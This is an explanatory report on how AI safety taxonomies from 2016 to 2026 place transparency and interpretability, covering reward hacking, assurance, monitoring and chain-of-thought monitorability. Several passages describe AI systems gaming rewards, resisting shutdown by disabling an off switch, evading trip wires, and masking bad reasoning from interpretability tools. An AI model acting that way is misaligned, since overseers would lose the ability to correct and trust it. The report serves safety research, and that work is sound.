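# Taxonomies of machine-learning safety problems and the place each gives to transparency, 2016 to 2026

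## What a safety taxonomy sorts, and what transparency means

Machine-learning safety is the study of how to prevent harm from systems that learn from data. A household robot may break things on the way to its goal, a medical classifier may be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar scan, and a criminal may use a capable language model. Researchers organize this variety by publishing taxonomies, which divide safety problems, research areas or risks into a few named classes.

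Four of these schemes have been especially influential. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five research problems. In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance in the first post of the company's safety blog, which was announced on LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) set out Google DeepMind's division of risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

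Research into what a model is doing and why has no settled place in these schemes. It is missing from the five problems of 2016. In 2018 it is part of assurance, and in 2021 much of it falls under monitoring. In 2025 it belongs to none of the four risk areas but strengthens several of the defences against them. These changes do not necessarily mean that the research came to be seen as more important, because the schemes do not all sort the same kind of thing or use "transparency" in the same sense.

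### Four kinds of sorting question

In fire safety, for comparison, a list of the causes of fires would include faulty wiring and unattended stoves but not smoke detectors, since a missing detector doesn't start a fire. A list of what a safe building needs would include detection, and so would a list of research topics that deserve funding, perhaps under its own heading. A list that divided fires by who was responsible (arsonists, careless tenants, nobody) would also leave out detectors, although they help in every case. The people who wrote these lists might still agree completely about the value of smoke detectors.

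In 2016, Amodei and colleagues categorised safety problems by cause, "according to where in the process things went wrong", from the choice of an objective to the learning that follows. Opacity is not a step in that process. An engineer who cannot see inside a system may fail to notice that its objective is wrong, but the wrong objective causes the harm. This is a natural distinction, although accident investigators often count a failure to notice among the causes.

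The 2018 scheme lists the properties a safe system needs and the activities that secure them, and a list of this kind includes understanding the system as an item. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three headings in an introductory brief. In the brief, robustness keeps a system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, specification concerns how well its behaviour matches its designer's intentions, and assurance seeks to establish that human operators can analyse and understand it.

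Hendrycks and colleagues sorted research areas, presenting "four problems ready for research" with directions for work on each. A topic belongs on such a list if it has open questions that somebody could start on, so a method of inspection can qualify as easily as a defect.

In their 2025 scheme, Shah and colleagues grouped sources of harm by features such as "which actor, if any, has bad intent", because harms that share such features tend to call for similar countermeasures. A method for understanding models is not a source of harm, so however highly the researchers valued it, it had to appear somewhere in their plan other than as a fifth risk area.

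The schemes fit the questions only roughly. Robustness is a property of a system and monitoring is an activity, but both are also areas of research. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and Hendrycks and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive and its problems interdependent. The schemes also differ in scope. The 2016 paper covers accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design, while the 2025 paper covers harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly.

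For these reasons, a change in where taxonomies place transparency is weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds about it. Better evidence is what they say transparency research is for, how much of their plan depends on it, and whether they think it works yet.

### The parts of a model, and tools for reading them

All four schemes apply to neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers that determine this arithmetic are called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples, measures its error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. In reinforcement learning, the network acts instead of copying examples, and training uses a numerical score, called the reward, in place of the error to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model is a network trained on large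 amounts of text to produce more text.

Understanding a model is a problem because nobody writes its weights by hand. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They define interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies internal mechanisms. The survey counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and supports a causal claim, usually by changing something inside the model and observing how its behaviour changes.

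When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the weights of a trained model, which stay fixed, activations change with each input. They are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept and influence how the model responds to it. These patterns are often directions in the space of activations.

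A probe is a simple tool for testing whether a model's activations contain particular information. Researchers choose a property, such as the part of speech of a word, and train a small classifier to predict it from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, but researchers have to intervene on the activations to learn whether the model uses it.

Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a second, smaller network with two halves. An encoder $E$ turns a vector of activations $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z = E(h)$, and a decoder $D$ tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

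$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

over a large body of text. The left-hand term is the error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the absolute sizes of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. The hope is that each of the few entries still active on a given input will stand for something a person can name. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features researchers extract in this way may be illusory, or may play no causal role in the model.

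Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and people can read it directly, unlike the numbers inside the model.

### Four meanings of transparency

Amodei and colleagues explained transparency with the question "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?" People have since answered it in several ways that do not depend on one another.

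In its most demanding sense, transparency means understanding a system's internals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls an AI system legible to the extent that researchers and engineers can understand how it represents concepts internally. One reason to study internals is that, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical outputs may compute them differently, one from sound features and the other from shortcuts that break in new conditions. Another is that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. However, mechanistic analysis takes a lot of computing and researchers' time and is often incomplete, and even a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour it produces.

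Transparency can also mean honest and calibrated outputs. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "representative model outputs" and want them to help human operators decide when to trust a system and when to override it. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, or $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every $p$. For example, it rains on 70% of the days for which a calibrated system gives a 70% chance of rain. Anyone with a record of forecasts and weather can check this without examining the model's internals, but the check doesn't show how the model makes its forecasts. Honesty, meaning that a model asserts only what it believes, is harder to check because the belief can't be observed directly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest looking for inconsistency, since a model that contradicts itself has asserted at least one thing it does not believe.

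Readable written reasoning is a separate matter. Levine observes that people, including the engineers who design a system, can often follow its thinking only through its chain of thought, and that current safety practice relies on monitoring that text. After a hacking incident in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators relied on transcripts in which AI agents had reasoned about how to carry out the attack.

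For this to work, people must be able to read the text, and the text must be faithful to the computation behind it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes scoring readability from 0 to 4, based on whether a person with the user's language abilities can follow the reasoning unaided. A language model would assign the scores after calibration against human ratings. Even a full score would not show that the text was faithful, so *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls on running AI systems are feasible, treats readability and faithfulness separately. It reserves the term "faithful process monitorability" for cases where the written trace accurately reflects the model's causal computation, and finds that current evidence does not establish this. Levine also worries that new models are increasingly able to reason without a chain of thought. To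 the extent that they do, there is no text to read, and transparency again depends on studying the model's internals.

Finally, in public debate transparency often means disclosure by companies. The glossary of the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls this institutional transparency, meaning how much organisations publish about matters such as their training data, model architectures and safety measures. A developer could publish all of that and still not know how its model works. This report covers what people can learn about a system, so it leaves out disclosure, which is a question for law and company policy.

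The border is slightly blurred. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic's interface has settings that return a model's raw reasoning, a summary of it or neither, while outsiders see only summaries from OpenAI's reasoning models. A company can therefore read reasoning that is hidden from everyone else.

A single scheme can put these meanings under different headings, so there may be two correct answers to where it places transparency. Within monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues put calibrated and honest outputs under one heading and the search for hidden functions under another. Shah and colleagues treat interpretability as one supporting research area and put written reasoning under a different one, which they call safer design patterns.

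### Transparency and interpretability as terms

Authors disagree about whether transparency or interpretability is the broader term. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes transparency one part of interpretability. Transparency there concerns how a model works, at the level of the whole model, its individual components or its training algorithm. The other part consists of post-hoc explanations, which may be useful without revealing the mechanism. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) treats transparency as the broader term, with a transparent system as the goal and an interpretable model as one way to achieve it.

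Other definitions make transparency a property that a model either has or lacks. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a model is transparent if it is understandable by itself, and interpretability is the ability to provide its meaning in terms a human can understand. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) also calls a model transparent if it is interpretable by itself. By that standard, a short decision tree is transparent but a large language model is not, no matter how much researchers learn about it from probes and autoencoders.

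*A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (2021) criticizes writers for often using the terms interchangeably. It defines transparency as "providing insight into an ML model" and notes that some people call this interpretability. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, interpretability concerns the inner workings of a model, while algorithmic transparency is broader. It covers how developers trained the model, what data they used, which features of an input affected the output, and what the model would have decided in other circumstances.

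Comparing taxonomies written nine years apart requires fixed definitions, or a change of wording will look like a change of view. It is most useful to use "transparency" for the broad aim of letting people understand what an AI system is doing and why, and "interpretability" for the research that pursues this aim, mainly by studying a model's internals. By these definitions, a probe is an interpretability tool. A well-calibrated forecast contributes to transparency without any interpretability, and a chain of thought contributes to transparency only to the extent that it is faithful to the model's reasoning.

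## 2016: transparency outside the five concrete problems

In June 2016, Amodei and five other researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Announcing it on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that an ordinary machine-learning group could start on, "ready for experimentation today", and proposed experiments for each of the five they chose. Olah called these five problems "minor issues today" that would matter more for future systems.

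### Three causes and five problems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deals only with accidents. Broadly, an accident occurs when a system designed for a particular task produces "harmful and unexpected results". Amodei and colleagues also give a narrower definition, in which the harm comes from a wrong objective function, carelessness about the learning process, or some other error in implementing machine learning. Neither definition covers a criminal who trains a system to break into websites, because he gets the result he wanted.

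An objective function is the formula that scores how well a system is doing, such as the share of words a speech recogniser gets right or a Go program's chance of winning. Amodei explained its importance in an interview published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016). It is the first of three places to look when a system misbehaves, along with the difficulty of evaluating the objective and the learning process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* derives its five problems from these causes and illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

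If the objective is wrong, the system does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. One such error is leaving things out of the objective, which leads to negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path if that is faster. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list everything. A general penalty on change looks more promising. The designer could subtract a multiple of the distance $d(s_t, s_0)$ between the room's state at time $t$ and its initial state. However, the robot would then resist changes made by anyone else. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, although doing nothing is hard to define for a robot already holding a heavy box.

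The other way to get the objective wrong is to write one that allows reward hacking, in which the system satisfies the objective without doing what the designer intended. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can disable its vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. If a designer rewards the robot for using bleach, because cleaning usually goes well when it uses a lot, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain.

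The problem of scalable oversight arises from the second cause, when the designer can recognise good behaviour but it isn't practical to judge it often. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone. It could ask everyone in the office about every object, but Amodei said in the interview that he might as well then do the cleaning himself. So the robot has to rely on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these don't fully match what people want. Amodei and colleagues propose a setting in which an agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes and must learn which of these easier signals predict it. A first experiment would reveal the reward in a random 10% of episodes of a simple control task and measure whether the agent still learns nearly as fast.

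The third cause is the learning process, since even a system with a correct objective can do harm if it has too little data, poorly chosen data, or a model too simple for the task. Safe exploration is the problem of avoiding harm while trying things out. The robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift occurs when a system is trained on examples from one distribution, $p_0$, and then used on another, $p^*$. A robot that learned on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap.

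The causes overlap in practice. A substitute that is easier to evaluate than the true objective is also a slightly wrong objective, and Amodei and colleagues note that such substitutes make side effects and reward hacking worse.

### One line among the related topics

Amodei and colleagues list transparency as a separate topic only near the end of the paper, in a section on related efforts. It is one of six topics they draw from research on the social impact of AI, along with privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy, and they give a one-line question for each. They describe many of the topics in this research as closely related to accidents. They do not take on transparency research themselves, but they say work on the six topics has "both urgency and great promise".

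The entry cites four works, all of which use pictures to try to understand networks. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah (2015) drew maps of activations that place two inputs close together if the network represents them similarly. One map showed how an English-to-French translation model represented whole English sentences. To Olah's surprise, the sentences were grouped largely by their first word. Perhaps this was because the model was about to produce the first word of the translation, but the map alone could not confirm that.

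The other three works use activation maximisation, which finds out what a unit in an image network responds to by constructing an image that excites it. The procedure starts from an arbitrary image, often random noise, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write the goal as finding an image

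$$x^* = \arg\max_x \bigl(a_i(x) - P(x)\bigr),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on image $x$ and $P(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. Without the penalty, the search tends to end in extreme pixel values and fine patterns that excite the unit but resemble nothing. Yosinski and colleagues also built a viewer that displays activations live as a person moves objects in front of a webcam. With it they found a group of units that responded to human, cat and lion faces, although the network's training data had no category for faces.

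In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used a similar method to draw what a network had learned about dumbbells, and the drawings included a muscular arm holding the weight. They guessed that the network had been trained only on photographs of dumbbells with someone holding them. This is the best of the early examples because the picture showed a mistake that a person could understand and might correct with different training photographs.

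In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) made the pictures far more lifelike. They took a second network that earlier work had trained to produce realistic images, and searched only among its outputs. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was. They also conceded that "there is no way to rigorously measure human-interpretability", so a researcher had to judge by eye whether a picture explained anything.

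In 2016, interpretability could turn up surprises, such as a picture of a dumbbell with an arm attached, but it could not show that a network was free of faults. None of the four works examined a reinforcement-learning agent, the kind of system that most worried Amodei and colleagues, so none tested whether interpretability could reveal what an agent such as a cleaning robot was trying to achieve.

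### Transparency within the five problems

The word "transparency" also appears twice in the discussion of the five problems. Both times it refers to something an agent does, not to a way of examining the agent's internals.

The first is the reward autoencoder, a proposal for reducing side effects. The agent's actions encode its reward function, and an observer tries to decode the reward function from them. Training would favour actions that make this easy, a property Amodei and colleagues call "goal transparency". If a robot smashes a vase while carrying a box across a room, the observer can't be sure whether its goal was to move the box or to break the vase. The goal is easier to infer when nothing gets broken, so training the robot to make its goal clear might also discourage side effects.

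The second comes under scalable oversight. Suppose a robot's true reward comes from an occasional careful inspection, and between inspections the robot has to predict the result from easily observed signals, such as whether the user looks pleased. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user looks pleased but the inspection goes badly, so the user's reaction no longer predicts the reward. Amodei and colleagues suggest that an agent in this position "may" have an incentive to communicate and be transparent, since it needs these signals to stay accurate. The argument depends on a reliable inspection, because the robot would benefit from hiding the mess if the inspector never looked under the rug either.

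Calibration also appears among the five problems, though it is not called transparency. A system facing distributional shift should perform well on unfamiliar inputs and recognise when it is performing badly. To study this, Amodei and colleagues propose training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence remains accurate on noisy and accented speech. Hendrycks and colleagues put calibration under monitoring when they revised the list in 2021, but in 2016 it was part of robustness.

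Amodei and colleagues suggest using trip wires to catch reward hacking. The designer deliberately leaves a weakness in the system that an agent with the right goals would not exploit, monitors it, and stops the agent at once if it exploits the weakness. This doesn't require anyone to understand the agent's internals. But they point out that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it while doing harm in less obvious ways. An untouched trip wire is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it becomes weaker as agents become more capable. A method of reading an agent's goals could fill this gap, although the paper doesn't propose one.

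Another of its suggestions, model lookahead, comes closer to transparency. Some agents plan by using a model of the world to predict the results of their actions. A designer could penalise such an agent for planning to overwrite its reward function, because a penalty would have no effect once the agent had done so. This requires a plan that the designer's reward can be applied to. An agent with an explicit planner has one, but in many neural networks any plan would be hidden in the activations.

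### Why opacity is not one of the problems

Amodei and colleagues don't explain why they left transparency out of the five problems, so any explanation is an inference. Their sorting rule probably accounts for most of the omission, since it counts a wrong objective as a cause but not the failure to notice it. Suppose two identical cleaning robots have a reward function that ignores vases. One robot's engineers have a perfect tool for reading its internals, and the other's have nothing. If neither team checks its robot before switching it on, both robots break vases. The tool prevents this only if someone uses it in time and then corrects the reward function.

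This explains why there is no sixth problem called opacity, but not why interpretability is missing from the remedies. The paper suggests several remedies for each problem, and inspecting the agent's internals would have fitted well beside trip wires. The crudeness of interpretability tools in 2016 is at best a partial explanation, since the paper suggests plenty of other remedies that nobody had made work, including the reward autoencoder. Amodei and colleagues may have regarded transparency as a neighbouring field with its own literature, like privacy or fairness.

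Amodei, Olah and their co-authors probably valued transparency research. Chris Olah, who shared first authorship with Amodei, co-wrote two of the four works cited in the transparency entry, and Amodei introduced him in the interview as someone who had done a lot of work on visualisation. Olah later became a leading interpretability researcher. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) describes its research as a continuation of the 2015 pictures. By 2020 he was at OpenAI, where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the connections between neurons and reported in *Zoom In* that they had found meaningful algorithms in networks' weights. He later made the case for interpretability as a safety method in its own right, but in 2016 he could value the research and still help write a list of problems that left it out.

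### The socio-technical objection

Raji and Dobbe (2023) later criticized the idea of an accident itself in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They examined real incidents and concluded that the vocabulary of AI safety captures a range of the problems but does not fully explain how systems and their safety mechanisms fail in use. They argue that the field concentrates on departures from what the designer intended, and they call for a broader "socio-technical framing" that considers a system together with the people and institutions around it.

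In Conn's interview, Amodei discussed an incident in which Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. He treated it as distributional shift. Much of the training data showed white people, and the classifier should have detected that the images were unfamiliar and labelled them more cautiously. This is a reasonable diagnosis of the classifier, but it takes the training data as given. People chose those photographs and decided that the software was ready for release. A socio-technical account would count their decisions, and whatever made those decisions seem acceptable, as part of what went wrong.

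Such an account also makes it harder to leave transparency off the list. If the process includes the people who test and approve a system, it can go wrong when they fail to notice a fault, which is more likely if the system is opaque. In the imaginary office, the causes would include the team's failure to check its robot before switching it on, as well as the reward function.

The photo incident is a poor argument for interpretability in particular, though, because a tester with a few hundred well-chosen photographs could probably have found the fault without looking at the model's activations.

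## 2018 to 2019: interpretability as a means of assurance

None of the five problems listed in 2016 was an obvious heading for methods of inspecting a system. In 2018, DeepMind's safety team published *Building safe artificial intelligence*, a blog post in which Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an earlier DeepMind paper, had used only the first two categories. Assurance covered both understanding an AI system and controlling it while it runs. In announcing the post, Vika quoted its claim that the three areas gave "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research".

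### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

Ortega and Maini distinguish three specifications. The ideal specification describes a system that does exactly what its operator wants, including what the operator never thought to mention. The design specification is what engineers use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the one that best describes what the system does. A specification problem exists when the revealed specification differs from the ideal one.

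Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain the distinction with a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally it gets the mug to its new place within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. A learning algorithm can't use that sentence, so the designer writes a formula that encourages the robot to keep away from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. A simple formula of this kind would be

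$$r = a\,d - b\,t - c\,e,$$

where $d$ is the robot's smallest distance from any other object, $t$ is the time it takes, $e$ is how far the mug ends up from its target, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive weights.

This formula has no term for the condition of the mug. A robot that drops the mug onto its target from a height saves time and loses no reward, even if the mug breaks. The robot follows the formula perfectly, and the fault is the gap between the ideal and design specifications.

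A gap can also open between the design and revealed specifications. Suppose the target was always at the left-hand end of the table during training. The robot may have learned to carry mugs to the left, and it will keep doing so after someone moves the target to the right. The formula would give this behaviour a poor score, but it no longer influences the robot once training is over. An engineer could notice the missing term for breakage by studying the formula, but the habit of going left isn't in the formula. To find it, someone has to watch the robot with the target in a new place or examine what the robot has learned.

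Others soon borrowed the vocabulary. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a November message to a mailing list on system safety, passed on the terms "revealed" and "ideal" and remarked that the problem is not peculiar to machine learning, or even to software. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) adapted the three levels to algorithms that, like evolution, keep producing new kinds of solution. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but people pursue stand-ins such as satisfying hunger, which served their ancestors well and now contributes to obesity.

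Ecoffet and colleagues class the hunger example as a robustness problem because the stand-in failed when the environment changed. Ortega and Maini call a system robust if it stays within safe limits when disturbed, either by avoiding trouble or by recovering from it, and they count distributional shift as a disturbance. The robot that always goes left also faced a distributional shift, so its fault could go under either heading.

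### Monitoring and enforcement

Assurance is needed because careful engineering can remove many faults before release but not all of them, so people still have to inspect and correct a system once it is running. Rudner and Toner worry most about specification problems that don't appear in tests, and they know of no widely applicable evaluation or theory that can keep a system's revealed specification in line with the ideal one. One of their examples is a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés. Amazon had trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired, and engineers took several months to discover that it gave lower ratings to résumés with words such as "women's". CSET notes that aircraft builders can use control theory to guarantee an extremely low chance of failure. Machine learning offers no such guarantee, so more depends on monitoring the system in use.

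Assurance consists of monitoring, which means inspecting a system to analyse and predict its behaviour, and enforcement, which means having ways to control and restrict it. Ortega and Maini place interpretability under monitoring, and interruptibility, the ability to stop a system safely, under enforcement. Neither is much use without the other. A supervisor who can tell that a robot is about to carry a mug to the wrong end of the table can't prevent it without a stop button, and one who has the button but can't tell where the robot is heading will press it too late, or so often that the robot is useless.

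The other monitoring methods in the post include screening a system's behaviour, keeping traces of its activity, and machine theory of mind, in which one network learns to predict what other agents will do. They also include trip wires, which Amodei and colleagues had suggested as a remedy for reward hacking. The post uses "interpretability" broadly. Its example is a medical system that issues an explanation with each diagnosis, so that doctors can check the reasoning before approving the diagnosis. This transparency comes through the system's outputs, and it helps the doctors only if the explanation is faithful to how the system reached the diagnosis.

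The enforcement methods include human override and boxing, which confines a system so that it can affect the outside world only through a few controlled channels. Interruptibility is hard to achieve because a system that maximises reward has an incentive to keep itself running. Suppose its total reward will be $V$ if it continues and zero if someone switches it off, which will happen with probability $p$. Disabling the switch raises its expected reward from $(1-p)V$ to $V$, so it gains by doing this whenever the reward it gives up in the process is less than $pV$. Interruptions can also teach a system unintended behaviour. For example, if people keep stopping a robot near the stairs, it may learn to avoid stairs.

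*AI Safety Gridworlds* classed safe interruptibility as a specification problem, presumably because an agent that resists its off switch has the wrong incentives. A year later the same problem was classed under assurance, where the concern is whether the operator's off switch works. Both placements are reasonable.

The requirement has grown as AI agents have taken on longer tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. Whoever controls the agent's environment is responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary, since stopping an agent does not reverse a payment it has already made.

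In the 2018 scheme, engineers specify the system and make it robust, and people inspect it only afterwards, in operation. If the mug robot's activations show that it is heading for the left instead of the target, assurance lets someone stop it. But the engineers could also use this finding to add training examples with the target on the right, which would narrow the gap between the design and revealed specifications. Interpretability would then help improve the system, a use that the monitoring heading leaves out. This omission does not mean that Ortega and Maini objected to such uses, since they were sorting problems and gave each one a single place.

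### The Georgetown briefs

The scheme reached policymakers through CSET's 2021 overview of AI safety. There was also a personal connection, as Rudner and Toner thank Maini for feedback on their specification brief. The overview's one-sentence definition of assurance covers understanding a system but leaves out enforcement, the means of controlling it, so assurance comes close to meaning interpretability.

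In a companion brief on interpretability, Rudner and Toner (2021) introduce it as "a means to enable assurance". Operators could use it to check that a system works as intended and to get an explanation when it does something unexpected. The brief also makes a legal argument. When a rejected job candidate sues for discrimination, or a bank customer asks about a low credit limit, they assume that somebody can find out how the employer or bank reached its decision. That assumption fails if a machine-learning system made the decision and nobody can explain it.

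Rudner and Toner think that "black box" is not quite the right term for a neural network, because anyone who has the model can read its parameters. In a linear model that predicts a salary as

$$w_1 \times \text{age} + w_2 \times \text{years of schooling},$$

reading the parameters is enough, since each weight belongs to a single variable. A deep network has millions or billions of parameters, and the difficulty is to connect them to concepts that people care about.

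The tools in the brief fall well short of this. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's classification, and one such map showed that a network had identified a sailboat partly from the sea around it. But the map doesn't help an operator see what would have led to a different answer. Rudner and Toner also include pictures of what the layers of an image classifier detect, and concede that these don't help anyone judge whether the classifier is accurate, fair or reliable, which is what an operator seeking assurance needs to know. They conclude that no existing approach is satisfactory, and that the best option for now may be to use simpler models where possible.

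Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, turned the three areas into three kinds of failure. An assurance failure occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system in operation, so their definition includes the half that CSET's overview had left out. They also treat an inability to monitor a system as a type of failure in itself, alongside a faulty objective, whereas Amodei and colleagues did not count an engineer's inability to see inside a system as a cause of accidents.

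CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (February 2022) searched the scientific literature for groups of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be. According to a note, this division derives from Ortega and Maini's categories and from a list of research topics by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Interruptibility no longer appears. Within four years, interpretability had gone from one item in half of a category to a whole category, but CSET was looking for bodies of research, and interpretability was a large and recognisable one.

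The meaning of assurance has continued to vary. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines it as the broader process of determining whether a system performs as expected, which requires appropriate specification, design and verification. Assurance therefore depends on specification, whereas Ortega and Maini had made specification a separate area.

### Olah's wider case

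The idea that interpretability could be more than a check is at least as old as the DeepMind scheme. Hase and Shen, in *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers*, observe that interpretability went from a bullet point in 2016 to entire research directions in safety agendas by 2020. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) made a much wider case for it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Evan Hubinger wrote the post after long discussions with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and warned that it was his own interpretation. Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views, and gave much of the credit to colleagues and to the researchers around *Distill*, a journal he had founded.

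Olah considered auditing the most important use. Before releasing a model, developers would examine what it had learned. If they found it pursuing a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they would discard it and try again. This is close to what Ortega and Maini meant by monitoring, although much of it happens before the system is in operation. Olah did not want auditors to depend on luck, so his team tested its methods with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another must identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Because the right answer is known, researchers can use the game to check whether a tool works, which they could not do with the dumbbell drawings of 2015.

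The next use, deliberate design, is not a form of assurance. Researchers mostly improved models by trying many techniques and keeping whatever scored well. With better tools, they could understand why a model worked and use that to improve it and foresee how it might fail. Olah also expected attitudes to change. By analogy, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done the analysis.

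Developers could also give a model feedback on how it reaches its answers, much as teachers ask students to show their work. In simplified form, training would minimise

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{process}},$$

where $L_{\text{answer}}$ measures errors in the output, $L_{\text{process}}$ measures what overseers dislike in the reasoning that their tools display, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reasoning counts. Olah and his co-authors had already proposed feedback of this kind in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which came out in March 2018, six months before DeepMind's post. They hoped to train models to make decisions "for the right reasons". They also saw the danger. A model can reduce $L_{\text{process}}$ by reasoning better, or by changing its internals so that the tools display something acceptable while the bad reasoning continues. In the second case the developers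 have also spoiled the tool they need for auditing.

Olah's most unusual proposal was microscope AI, Nick Cammarata's term for training a network to make predictions, studying its internals to learn what it had discovered about the world, and then having people act on that knowledge themselves. Olah liked to contrast Google Translate, which gives people translations, with an imaginary interface that would give them all the linguistic knowledge inside the model. People would gain the knowledge without building an agent that acts on its own. Interpretability would be the system's whole purpose, a bigger role than DeepMind gave it in 2025, when it called interpretability an "enabler" of other safety measures. But Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents, and he mostly put his hopes in other uses of interpretability.

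Much of this depended on changing how the field worked. Machine-learning researchers built careers on papers that set new benchmark records, so those who explained existing models got little credit. *Distill* was meant to give such work the standing of academic publication. Olah thought interpretability would attract researchers without much computing power, and he hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who were used to tracing mechanisms that nobody had designed.

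### Objections to Olah's case

Olah accepted that better understanding could also help people build more powerful AI sooner. He argued that if design based on understanding worked better than automated trial and error, it would speed up progress but also make alignment easier. If it worked less well, there would be little acceleration, and auditing would still be useful.

Raemon, a commenter on Hubinger's post, was suspicious of this argument because it seemed clever. Raemon imagined a world in which opaque methods could never produce general intelligence, but partly understood methods could produce it without making it safe. Hubinger replied that evolution had already produced general intelligence by blind search. Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's 2025 paper, did not find the argument clever, because engineers in most fields get things to do what they want by understanding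 how the parts work. Companies have since trained far more capable models without understanding their internals, which makes Raemon's scenario less likely but also weakens the hope that deliberate design would replace trial and error.

Wei Dai questioned whether full understanding was possible. Olah compared interpretability to running a compiler in reverse, turning a network into code that people could read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. Dai asked what "faithful" could mean, given that networks work with continuous quantities and ordinary code is discrete. Gabriel Goh, of Olah's team, proposed as a working definition that the readable version must be able to replace the original network without affecting its final accuracy. This is a demanding standard compared with most explanations, but it is too weak for safety. If a model does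 something dangerous on one input in a million, a readable version that omits this behaviour will have almost exactly the same accuracy.

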